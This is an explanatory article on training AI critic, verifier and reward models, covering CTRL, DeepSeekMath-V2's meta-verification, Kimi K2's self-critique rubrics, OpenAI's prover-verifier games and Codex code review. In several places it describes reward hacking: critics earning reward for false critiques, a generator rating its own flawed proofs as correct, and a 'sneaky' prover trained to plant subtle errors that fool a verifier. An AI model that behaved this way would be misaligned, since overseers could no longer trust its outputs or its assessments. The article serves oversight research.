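Suppose two of the eight critiques lead to working programs. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so those two critiques each get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six each get about −0.58. Training makes critiques like the two successful ones more likely. If all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the critic learns nothing from that program.

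This stage comes after a shorter round of supervised training. The researchers ran each program and gave the model the results as a hint, such as an input with its expected and actual output. The model used the hint to write a critique, and the researchers then trained it to write the same critique without the hint.

CTRL does not rely on human-written critiques, for two reasons. The helpfulness of a critique is hard to measure directly, and critics such as Shepherd and CriticGPT depend on critiques annotated by people, which limits how much data a developer can collect. CTRL used 18,820 problems, with four starting programs for each problem and eight critiques of each program. That makes about 600,000 critiques in one pass through the data, far more than people could practically write.

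The table shows how many problems from CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, each combination solved.

| Critic | Qwen2.5-Coder revises once | Qwen2.5-Coder revises five times | GPT-4o revises once | GPT-4o revises five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.4% | 9.2% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 12.5% | 21.0% | 20.6% |
| CTRL | 11.8% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 25.5% |

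Without any revision, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.9% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 20.6%. The paper's headline improvement of 106.1% is the rise from 7.9% to 16.2%. A single round with CTRL worked as well as having the untrained model write critiques after seeing the test results, although the CTRL critic did not see them. CTRL also rarely broke working programs, which had been the main problem after the supervised stage.

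The gains were smaller elsewhere. Across three programming benchmarks, five rounds with CTRL raised GPT-4o's average from 43.5% to 45.8%. On one of them, LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored 33.4% after a single round with CTRL, lower than the 35.4% it scored with the untrained critic. The critics can be compared fairly because each had the same number of rounds, but the figures without revision come from a single attempt, so some of the improvement over them may come from the extra computation.

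Xie and colleagues present their critic's help to GPT-4o as evidence for scalable oversight, because a weaker model improved a stronger model's work. They use the term more loosely than OpenAI's researchers originally did, since the judgment came from the tests and no person used the critiques to judge anything.

The reward doesn't require a critique to be true either. A critic could write that remove_negatives crashes on an empty list, which is false, and suggest building a new list instead. The generator would follow the suggestion, the new program would pass, and the critic would get the full reward. A rater who read the same critique would learn something false about the function.

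One of the critic's published comments mixed useful and dubious advice. The program under review was supposed to count certain parts of a string of zeros and ones, but it counted some of them twice. The comment flagged the mishandled overlap, then recommended checking every possible part with nested loops, which is simple but slow. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the original ones.

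*Critique-RL* (2025) addresses part of this problem by also rewarding the critic directly for correctly judging whether an answer is right. This makes the critic's verdicts more reliable, but a correct verdict can still come with a false explanation.

### Does learning to criticize improve answers?

CTRL improves a generator's results while the critic is helping, but leaves the generator itself unchanged. Two other studies from 2025 trained a model to criticize and then tested how well that same model answered questions. These studies are the most direct tests of whether training on criticism makes a model more capable.

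*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared two kinds of supervised training for mathematics. In the usual kind, a model sees a question and learns to reproduce a correct answer. In critique fine-tuning, it sees a question and an answer that may be wrong, and learns to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of the answer. At test time, both models only solve problems.

The models that learned from critiques did 4 to 10% better across six mathematics benchmarks. The advantage held for three families of starting models, Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math, and didn't depend much on which model wrote the flawed answers or the critiques. The method also matched SimpleRL, a reproduction of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for reasoning, while using 1/140 as much computation as SimpleRL.

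These models learned to solve problems better without practicing on correct solutions, which is good evidence that critiques can be valuable training data. The evidence that criticizing itself helps is weaker, because GPT-4o's critique of a wrong solution may explain the right step and so teach the model some mathematics. The experiment doesn't show that a model could improve just by criticizing its own work.

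*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) tested a similar idea on models that process images and text. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B only on critic tasks, using 40,000 examples. They compared the result with the original model and with ThinkLite-VL, Vision-R1, MM-Eureka and VL-Rethinker, four versions of the same model whose developers had trained them specifically to reason about images and text.

The critic answered questions much better than its starting model and matched or surpassed the four specialists. The researchers also trained ThinkLite-VL on the same 40,000 critic examples, and it improved further, with the best results on several tests of visual understanding and reasoning. Critic training therefore seems to have added something that the earlier training on answers had not, although extra training of another kind might have helped too.

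Comparing the critic with its starting model isolates the effect of critic training better than most studies in this field do, but it doesn't show which part of the training mattered. A critic also practices reasoning carefully before committing to a judgment, which could improve its answers even if finding flaws has no special value. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to train a third model for the same length of time on a different reasoning task.

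In both studies, the gain came from having one model learn both to generate and to critique. Neither study used a critic to supply rewards or ratings for a separate generator, and this approach has little to do with helping a rater notice mistakes.

### Right verdicts with poor reasons

By 2026, the standard way to train reward models that write critiques was to reward them for reaching the correct verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this reward affects the critiques. In mathematics, a model is unlikely to reach the right answer through bad reasoning, because there are so many possible answers. A reward model that compares two responses has only two possible verdicts, so it can more easily reach the right one with a flawed critique.

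Guessing can therefore account for many correct verdicts. Suppose a model understands 60% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. It will judge about 80% of all the pairs correctly, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. The training algorithm rewards the critiques that accompany those guesses as much as the others.

In one of the researchers' examples, a model compares two explanations of the French Revolution. It writes that both are factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. A person also preferred the first, but did so because the second was inaccurate and put most of the blame on Louis XVI's weakness. The model's verdict is right, but a student who relied on its critique would accept the second explanation as accurate.

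Wang and colleagues at Alibaba looked for correct verdicts with flawed critiques, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing. When the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a small reward model trained on verdicts. Gemini and Claude are general-purpose models, so training on verdicts can't be the only cause of the flawed critiques.

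"Flawed" here means too different from what a person wrote. A model that found a real problem the person hadn't mentioned could count as wrong, so the percentages may be too high. They are also estimates from comparisons made by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers tested that measure on 49 critiques they had annotated for quality. They compared it with asking a model whether each critique was correct.

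| Model doing the judging | Accuracy without a human critique | Accuracy when comparing main points with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

Each critique counts for about two percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the gaps between the columns are large. The models judged a critique poorly when given it alone and much better when they could also see what a person had written. OpenAI argued for critics on the assumption that checking a critique is easier than finding a flaw, but these models often failed to check critiques correctly.

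Saunders and colleagues worried in 2022 that a model might detect a flaw without naming it, which is a related problem. But a model that gives the right verdict with a poor critique may also have guessed, so these results don't show how often the model had detected the real flaw. In either case, the verdict provides the correct reward for training a generator, but the critique explains the flaw poorly to a person who reads it.

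### Human critiques as an answer key

Wang and colleagues responded by bringing human critiques back into training. Their reward depends on both the verdict and the critique:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique doesn't match the person's
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique matches

The value of λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the match counts. GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from both critiques and measures their overlap with an F1 score, which falls if the critic leaves out the person's points or adds others. Recall alone counts only how many of the person's points appear, so a critic can raise it just by making a longer list. The researchers avoided it because it tended to cause reward hacking.

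They trained two models this way, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. After about 70 training steps, both chose the better answer more often than versions trained only on verdicts. Better critiques therefore improved the verdicts as well as helping human readers.

Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets contain only verdicts. The researchers therefore trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward that a critique would receive if a human critique were available. They kept updating MetaRM as the critic changed, because a critic in training soon produces critiques unlike those MetaRM was trained on. This method worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data.

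*ENGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reducing a human critique to one number discards most of its content. Its method instead turns the critique into a rubric, a list of points that a good critique should cover. The training data had 12,000 examples with human critiques and 48,000 with only verdicts.

A large language model first converts the human critiques into rubrics. A smaller model learns from these to write rubrics for new examples, and another checks each critique against its rubric. The checker counts how many points the critique covers correctly (m), leaves out (u) or gets wrong (e):

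critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose a rubric for comparing remove_negatives with a longer, correct function has four points. A critique correctly explains two of them, that the short function skips a number and that the longer one doesn't (m = 2). It omits that the longer function returns a new list (u = 1) and wrongly claims that the short one leaves the original list unchanged (e = 1). Its score is 4/7, or about 0.57. If it had omitted both of the last two points, it would have scored 4/6, or about 0.67, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission.

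As in the Alibaba study, this score adds to the reward only when the verdict is right. The rubric also helps when every attempt at an example reaches the wrong verdict, which would normally teach the model nothing. The software shows the model one failed attempt with the points it missed or got wrong, but not the correct verdict, and has it try again. If the new verdict is right, the software adds the new attempt to the training data.

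Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. It outperformed the alternatives, including training on verdicts alone and Alibaba's method, across seven reward-model benchmarks. The finished reward model works without the rubric writer or the checker.

These studies returned to training models on human critiques, as OpenAI had done with its summary critic. That critic helped human raters, whereas the newer models replace them by producing the rewards. Still, a reward model whose critiques give the reasons a person would give should be easier to audit than one that guesses.

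### Critics fitted to one generator

Essays and research reports have no test suite, so a critic for them can't be trained with CTRL's reward. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) first examines what makes a critique of such work useful to a generator, by varying the critic and the generator separately on WritingBench, a writing benchmark.

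The usefulness of a critique depended heavily on the model that acted on it. Replacing a small critic with a larger one produced critiques that a judging model rated more highly, but on average the generator followed them no better, and its revisions improved only slightly more than before. When a larger generator revised the same text using the same critique, it followed the advice more closely and improved the text more.

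The researchers therefore trained the critic for one generator. Their reward, TAIScore, is a score from 1 to 10 produced by a model that receives the instruction, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. The score depends on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed the critique, whether the criticized aspect improved, and whether the text still fits the instruction. This prevents the critic from being rewarded for a useless comment when a capable generator ignores it and improves the text anyway.

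The researchers also train the generator. Whenever a revision is better than the original, they use the pair to teach the generator to prefer the revision. They then update the critic for the changed generator and repeat the process. On WritingBench, this raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 72.3 to 76.7. A trained critic of the same size was more useful than an untrained one with 120 billion parameters, and updating it along with the generator worked better than keeping it fixed.

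Unlike CTRL, this procedure changes the generator, so it is direct evidence that a critic can help train another model to write better. The evidence is limited because language models scored both the training examples and the final texts, and their scores may differ from readers' judgments in the same ways.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques in place of numerical scores for agents that browse the web or use tools. In reinforcement learning, "critic" has long meant a component that predicts how much reward an action will eventually bring. This critic instead describes what is likely to happen after an action and explains whether the action was a good choice. The agent revises its action in response, and training teaches it to choose the revised action from the start. The paper reports better results than existing training methods on reasoning,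 browsing and customer-dialogue tasks.

A critique fitted to a generator might still help a person, since TAIScore at least accounts for whether the weakness is real, which CTRL's reward does not. For example, a comment that a report leaves its own question unanswered is useful to both a writer and a reader.

But the reward favors critiques of flaws that the generator can fix. Suppose an essay's main argument rests on a false premise, and the generator can't build a better argument. A critique of the premise leads to no improvement and scores poorly, while a request for a clearer introduction leads to a small improvement and scores well. Over many examples, the critic could learn to leave out the most serious flaws. A person deciding how to rate the essay, or whether to trust it, would most need to know about the false premise.

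Kim and colleagues define a critique's usefulness by what the generator can do with it, and didn't set out to measure whether critiques help people. A study could test this by giving raters critiques from a critic trained with TAIScore and from one trained only to identify serious flaws, then measuring how many planted flaws they find with each. OpenAI's experiments with misleading summaries and altered code provide a model for such a test.

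A critic could also write separately for people and for models. In *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a model explains what is wrong with an answer, then adds an instruction for editing it, such as inserting a missing step before the conclusion. The explanation could help a person even if the instruction is meant for a model. On a five-point scale, people rated the relevance of the rubrics behind these critiques at 3.97, compared with 3.33 for a fixed checklist, but they didn't rate the explanations. GPT-5 judged 73% of the revisions to be improvements, but it had also written the critic's training examples.

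## Critics in the training of released models

Researchers used most of the critics they built between 2024 and 2026 to train small experimental models, or did not use them to train a generator at all. Evidence about released models is scarcer and varies in quality. The best comes from technical reports in which developers detail their own training, such as those the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek published in 2025. OpenAI published a study of a related method in 2024, but only as research. The claim that a critic helped train GPT-5 comes from press reports.

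### Kimi K2: a model that ranks its own answers

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and let anyone download its weights. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. In mathematics and programming, software can check the model's answers. For creative writing and open-ended questions it can't, so the model judges its own answers. Moonshot calls this the self-critique rubric reward, and it works as follows:

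1. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tunes the model on examples of people's preferences, so that it starts out as a competent judge.
2. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
3. Acting as the critic, the model compares the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
4. The ranking supplies the rewards, and training makes the higher-ranked answers more likely.
5. Throughout training, Moonshot updates the critic using the model's latest answers to tasks that software can check.

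Some rubrics describe a good answer in general as one that is clear and relevant, keeps the conversation flowing, and avoids flattery. Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Two strict rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not open by complimenting the user, and it must not explain why it is a good answer. Without the second rule, a generator might raise its score by praising its own work to the critic.

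Moonshot doesn't explain how a ranking becomes a number. Suppose the reward is the share of comparisons that an answer wins. Four answers would then get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. For each answer, training tries to reduce this quantity:

(reward − mean reward − τ × log(new probability / old probability))²

The quantity reaches zero when the model's probability of giving the answer has changed by a factor of e^((reward − mean reward)/τ). If τ is 1, training pushes the best answer toward 1.65 times its earlier probability and the worst toward 0.61 times. A larger τ makes these changes smaller. Despite the method's name, the generator learns only from the ranking. The method's description doesn't mention whether the critic first writes down what is wrong with each answer.

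The updates in the last step are meant to keep the critic accurate as the generator changes. If the model writes two solutions to an equation and software finds that only one is correct, the critic should prefer that one, and training can correct the critic when it doesn't. In its announcement of the model, Kimi describes this as using rewards that software can verify to improve estimates of rewards that it can't verify.

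That depends on whether skill at judging equations carries over to judging essays. A critic could get better at spotting wrong solutions and still prefer a glib essay. Moonshot writes that the skill does carry over, but doesn't appear to have published a comparison of critics with and without the updates.

Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favor answers that sound confident, a likely side effect because they discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation. If doctors disagree about which of two treatments is better, someone who asks might get an overconfident answer. This is the sort of consistent bias that McAleese and colleagues feared critics would introduce. Training on equations is unlikely to remove it, because it comes from the rubrics.

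Kimi K2 did well on open-ended tasks. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall, and first among models with downloadable weights, on LMSYS Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. On a creative writing test its win rate was 85.0%, compared with 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. A language model judged that test, and it may have rewarded some of the same qualities as Kimi K2's critic.

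The self-critique reward was only one part of the model's training. Model judges also discarded simulated tool-use sessions that failed their rubrics and detected unsupported factual claims. *Kimi K2* doesn't appear to include a test that isolates the self-critique reward, so although it is strong evidence that a company used a critic to train a released model, it is weak evidence that the critic improved the model.

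*Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation*, from July 2026, describes another problem with rewards of this kind, which arises when many criteria are combined into one score. For example, only one of several answers to a medical question might warn about a dangerous drug interaction, but that answer might otherwise be poor. If its total score is below average, training makes the whole answer less likely, including the warning. Over 57% of the samples in the study had this problem.

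The researchers addressed this by finding the words that satisfied the criterion and rewarding them separately. On medicine and science tests, this method gave better results than ordinary rubric rewards and needed about half as many training steps. The study shows that researchers were still refining rubric rewards in 2026, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot kept its version in later models.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the critic's complaints

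In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs. Developers had been training models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, but a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to check. DeepSeek instead trained a verifier to judge the whole proof (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*).

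They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and then give it a score. As long as its output had the right format, its reward was:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematician's score|

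This reward has the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in reward models trained only on verdicts. Suppose a proof divides by a number that could be zero, and a mathematician scores it 0. The verifier misses this error and instead reports a missing case that the proof actually covers. If the verifier also scores the proof 0, it receives the full reward even though its critique is false.

To prevent this, the researchers added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians graded some of the verifier's critiques, and the researchers used these grades to train another model, the meta-verifier. It judges whether the alleged flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became:

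reward = (1 − |verifier's score − mathematician's score|) × meta-verifier's grade

If the meta-verifier gives the false complaint a grade of 0, the verifier now gets no reward for it. On proofs held back from training, the average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier assigned both these grades and the rewards, so part of the increase may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier grades highly. The verifier's scores did not become more accurate, whereas in the work by Wang and colleagues, rewarding better critiques had also improved the verdicts.

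The researchers then trained a generator to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the generator scores its own proof the same as the verifier does and its account of the proof's flaws passes meta-verification. The table shows the reward in four cases.

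| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's assessment of its proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct, with sound reasons | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Minor errors, accurately described | 0.62 |
| 0 | Fatal flaw, accurately described | 0.24 |
| 0 | Correct | 0 |

A generator does best by repairing a flaw in its proof. If it can't, it does better by reporting the flaw than by hiding it.

### From helping labelers to replacing them

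As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and labeling new proofs took mathematicians longer. At first, Shao and colleagues had the verifier write several critiques of each proof to point labelers to possible flaws. OpenAI had planned to use CriticGPT for this kind of assisted rating.

They then noticed that models could do much of the work left to the labelers. The assumption behind OpenAI's critics, that checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one, seemed to hold for models too, and they needed fewer examples to learn it. DeepSeek used this to automate the labeling:

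1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that alleges a flaw, the software runs meta-verification several times and accepts the critique if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score pass, the proof gets that score. If no alleged flaw survives the checks, it gets 1. In unclear cases, the software discards the proof or sends it to a mathematician.

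In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. The researchers write that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't give figures. People's earlier scores still shaped the verifier, and people still checked the quality of the labels. One danger is that the verifier will give a perfect label to a proof with a flaw it always misses, and training on that label will teach the next verifier to miss the flaw too.

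DeepSeek's paper documents unusually clearly how an aid to human judgment became a source of training signal within a single project. The paper doesn't cite OpenAI's critic studies, and it isn't evidence that DeepSeek got the idea from OpenAI.

### How much did the verifier contribute?

With a large amount of computation, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs.

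For these results, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 critiques of each proof. It then used the critiques to revise the best proofs, producing about 500 new proofs per round for up to 16 rounds and stopping early if a proof passed all 64 critiques. Some of the success therefore came from this search rather than from training. Huang and Yang had already matched the Olympiad result without training a critic.

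DeepSeek also tested the model without letting it revise its proofs, on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high school competition. The model did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics tested. But the grader was DeepSeek's verifier, which had also supplied the generator's rewards, so the test may have favored the kind of proof the generator had learned to write.

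DeepSeekMath-V2 again used revision and search on another set of 60 problems, which human experts graded. It beat a version of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half. The hardest Olympiad-level problems remained difficult for the model.

The evidence that a critic improved the model is stronger here than for Kimi K2, because the verifier's judgments supplied the rewards throughout the generator's training. The researchers don't report training a generator without the verifier or without meta-verification, so although their results show that a model trained this way can write excellent proofs, they don't show how much worse it would have been with a simpler reward.

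### Prover-verifier games: answers that are easier to check

OpenAI had tried a different way of making answers easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the generator to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, could check. The verifier scores a solution but doesn't write a critique. The paper was published a month after OpenAI announced CriticGPT, and McAleese and Leike co-authored both studies.

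OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) begins with a model trained on grade-school math problems, whose reward depended only on the final answer. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones.

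To keep solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between the generator, which they call the prover, and a verifier that had used about a thousandth as much computation in pretraining. The game has several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role.
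3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, then begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

A solution's reward depends on how far its score is above the average for that problem. If the score is 0.8 above average, the helpful prover receives 0.8 for a correct solution and −0.8 for an incorrect one. The sneaky prover receives the reverse. Either prover receives −1 for any solution that scores below average.

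The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover worked out that Shawna was 9, then wrote that 5 times 9 was 36. By the third round its arithmetic was correct, but it had made Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times, which made the father 75 instead of 45.

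The game raised the helpful prover's accuracy about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone did. People could check its solutions about as well as those of the starting model. The researchers call the difference in accuracy a "legibility tax".

Training against a small model also helped people evaluate answers, even though the game involved no human judges. But OpenAI's test used easy problems, a very short time limit and only one kind of task. The method also needs known answers during training, so it can't directly produce rewards for essays. Moonshot and DeepSeek didn't report a comparable test of whether their critics made answers easier for people to evaluate.

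A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct, people became no better at judging its solutions. This result comes from a pilot study that the researchers think may be flawed.

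Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the sneaky prover could help train critics by supplying subtle errors, a job that contractors had done for CriticGPT.

They also suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem without having to be clear, and training another to rewrite the solution clearly. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tested this idea. Its translator model made solutions more readable without lowering accuracy. The researchers judged readability informally and left a study with human evaluators for later.

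### The "universal verifier" and GPT-5

OpenAI presented prover-verifier games as research and doesn't appear to have confirmed using them to train a released model. A year later, on August 4, 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that the company had a much more general verifier, in *Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon* by Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew. OpenAI released GPT-5 three days later.

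The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which draws on reporting by The Information, describes the universal verifier as a system that automatically rates answers, even for subjective tasks such as creative writing. It reports that OpenAI used the verifier in the experimental model that had just achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The article implies but doesn't state that the verifier helped train GPT-5. It also doesn't explain how the verifier works or whether it writes critiques.

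OpenAI has confirmed much less. In GPT-5's system card, a document about the model's training and safety, OpenAI writes that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which would be true with or without a universal verifier. OpenAI's Jerry Tworek discussed verifiers and reward design in The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (October 2025). But reinforcement learning always needs some way to score answers, so his discussion of verifiers doesn't confirm the story either.

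The most relevant statement came from Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model. He said in a podcast interview that the team had made progress on hard-to-verify tasks, and called this a departure from its earlier focus on verifiable rewards. This fits the press reports, but Brown was talking about the Olympiad model and did not describe the method.

The blog post *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?* quotes Brown's remarks but argues against the universal verifier as an explanation, for two main reasons. First, a verifier that is itself a language model makes mistakes, so the generator could learn to fool it. Second, the Olympiad model seemed to judge its own progress, writing "good" when a step went well and "seems hard" when it was stuck, which suggests that it wasn't relying on a separate verifier. The post proposes that OpenAI instead rewarded the model for being confident when right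 and penalized it for being confident when wrong.

DeepSeek's results later showed that a language model can provide useful rewards for proofs, even though a generator can learn to fool it. The results also weaken the second objection, because DeepSeek's generator learned to assess its own proofs from a separate verifier that rewarded accurate assessments. A model that checks itself may therefore have had a verifier during training. The alternative explanation is also incomplete, since a developer who wants to reward justified confidence still needs to know which proofs are right.

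Others guessed that the universal verifier was linked to OpenAI's earlier research. One forum user, proverestimator, wondered whether it resembled a form of debate similar to prover-verifier games, but the post gives no inside information. Prover-verifier games also depend on known answers, which creative writing doesn't have, so OpenAI would have had to change the method considerably. OpenAI could plausibly have used a general-purpose model judge in training, given what Moonshot had already published, but the public evidence doesn't establish that such a judge trained GPT-5 or that it was developed from CriticGPT.

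## Critics that still serve people

In 2025, while researchers were turning critics into reward models, OpenAI added an automatic code reviewer to Codex, its programming system. The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone must accept before they take effect. A programmer reads the comments and decides what to do about them.

Trębacz and colleagues presented the reviewer as both a safety measure and a product. Coding agents were writing more code than people could check carefully, and OpenAI didn't want to assume that the code was correct or the system writing it was trustworthy. By late 2025, the reviewer checked every pull request at the company.

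### What the reviewer adds to CriticGPT

CriticGPT was given a question and a short answer. Most other attempts at automatic code review gave the model a diff (the lines a change adds and removes) and sometimes a little of the surrounding code. The Codex reviewer can search all the files in a project's repository and run code.

Suppose a programmer fixes the faulty remove_negatives function by having it build and return a new list. The diff looks right, but the old function also changed the list it received. Another file might call remove_negatives(readings), ignore the returned list, and keep using readings, which after the fix would still contain the negative numbers. A reviewer that sees only the diff can only guess that such a file exists. With access to the repository, it can search for every call to the function and run the program to see whether it still works.

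Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the repository and could run code. They tested the two together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Further training for code review improved the results. They also had experienced software engineers judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but raised many false alarms, while the specially trained GPT-5-Codex made fewer wrong or unimportant comments.

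The engineers found these comments hard to judge. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said that it is hard to tell whether a comment is right if you don't maintain the code. Even on familiar code, Trębacz had several times thought a comment was wrong, then found after an hour's work that Codex was right. OpenAI's original case for critics was that checking a reported bug is easier than finding it. That may still be true here, because finding the bug unaided could have taken much longer, but these checks took far more work than running one line of code.

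### Which findings are worth reporting

Programmers stop reading a reviewer that often wastes their time. OpenAI therefore accepted that its reviewer would miss some real bugs in exchange for making fewer wrong comments. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of reporting a possible bug as:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

They don't give numbers, so the ones below are invented. These measure a programmer's time in minutes. A false alarm is assumed to waste 20 minutes beyond the time spent checking it, perhaps because the programmer changes code that was correct.

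| Finding | Chance it is correct | Minutes saved if correct | Minutes to check | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove_negatives skips a number | 95% | 60 | 2 | 57 − 2 − 1 = 54 |
| A function may be slow on long lists | 30% | 40 | 10 | 12 − 10 − 14 = −12 |
| A note in the code has a typo | 100% | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2 − 0 = −1 |
| Attackers may be able to read private files | 10% | 3,000 | 60 | 300 − 60 − 18 = 222 |

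The typo is certainly there, but pointing it out costs more than it saves. The warning about private files is probably wrong, yet it is worth an hour of someone's time because a real leak would be so expensive. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth reporting:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

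For the slow function this threshold is 50%, and for the private files it is about 2.6%.

The formula's weakness is that it treats each finding separately. If nine out of ten security warnings are wrong, programmers may stop checking them and miss the one that is right. The harm from a false alarm therefore has to include lost trust, which is hard to measure. The right balance also varies between projects, so developers can instruct the reviewer to report only severe and certain bugs or everything it finds. CriticGPT's length modifier adjusted the same balance, but it added the same bonus for every highlighted passage, regardless of how long a person would need to check the complaint.

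### What the deployment figures measure

In October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex cloud, the version of Codex that works on remote servers. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Over 80% of the reactions people left on its comments were positive.

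A code change is only a rough sign that a comment was correct. A programmer might add an unnecessary check because that is quicker than working out whether the comment is right, especially if Codex writes the fix. Another might agree with a comment but put off the fix. Sometimes a programmer rewrites the line for an unrelated reason.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, used a stricter measure on 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Among suggestions that included replacement code, they counted one as adopted only if the author's new code was more similar to the suggestion than to the original and the change survived into the accepted version. By this measure, authors adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. These results don't contradict OpenAI's figures, because the agents came from several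 companies and an author can act on a correct comment without using the suggested code.

Adopted AI suggestions also increased code size and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did. McAleese and colleagues had worried that critics could introduce consistent biases into training data. Accepting one reasonable-looking comment after another may bias a codebase in a similar way, although the AI agents may have commented on problems that take more code to fix.

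The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. Comments on Codex's code may be less accurate, or people may care less about improving code they didn't write. The 36% figure doesn't measure how many of the other requests contained bugs that the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted requests later needed bug fixes, which would be better evidence that the reviewer helps, but they give no figures.

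### Testing reviewers on known bugs

Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss bugs by testing them on old pull requests whose bugs people have since confirmed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 such requests from 98 open-source projects for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They gave each review agent the repository and the proposed change without mentioning that there was a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the known bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

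The agent with Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before accepting the change, and 64.2% of those people found only afterward. CriticGPT's test on natural bugs included only mistakes that a rater had already noticed. The newer result is good evidence that AI reviewers can find bugs that people missed, which is what people most need from a critic.

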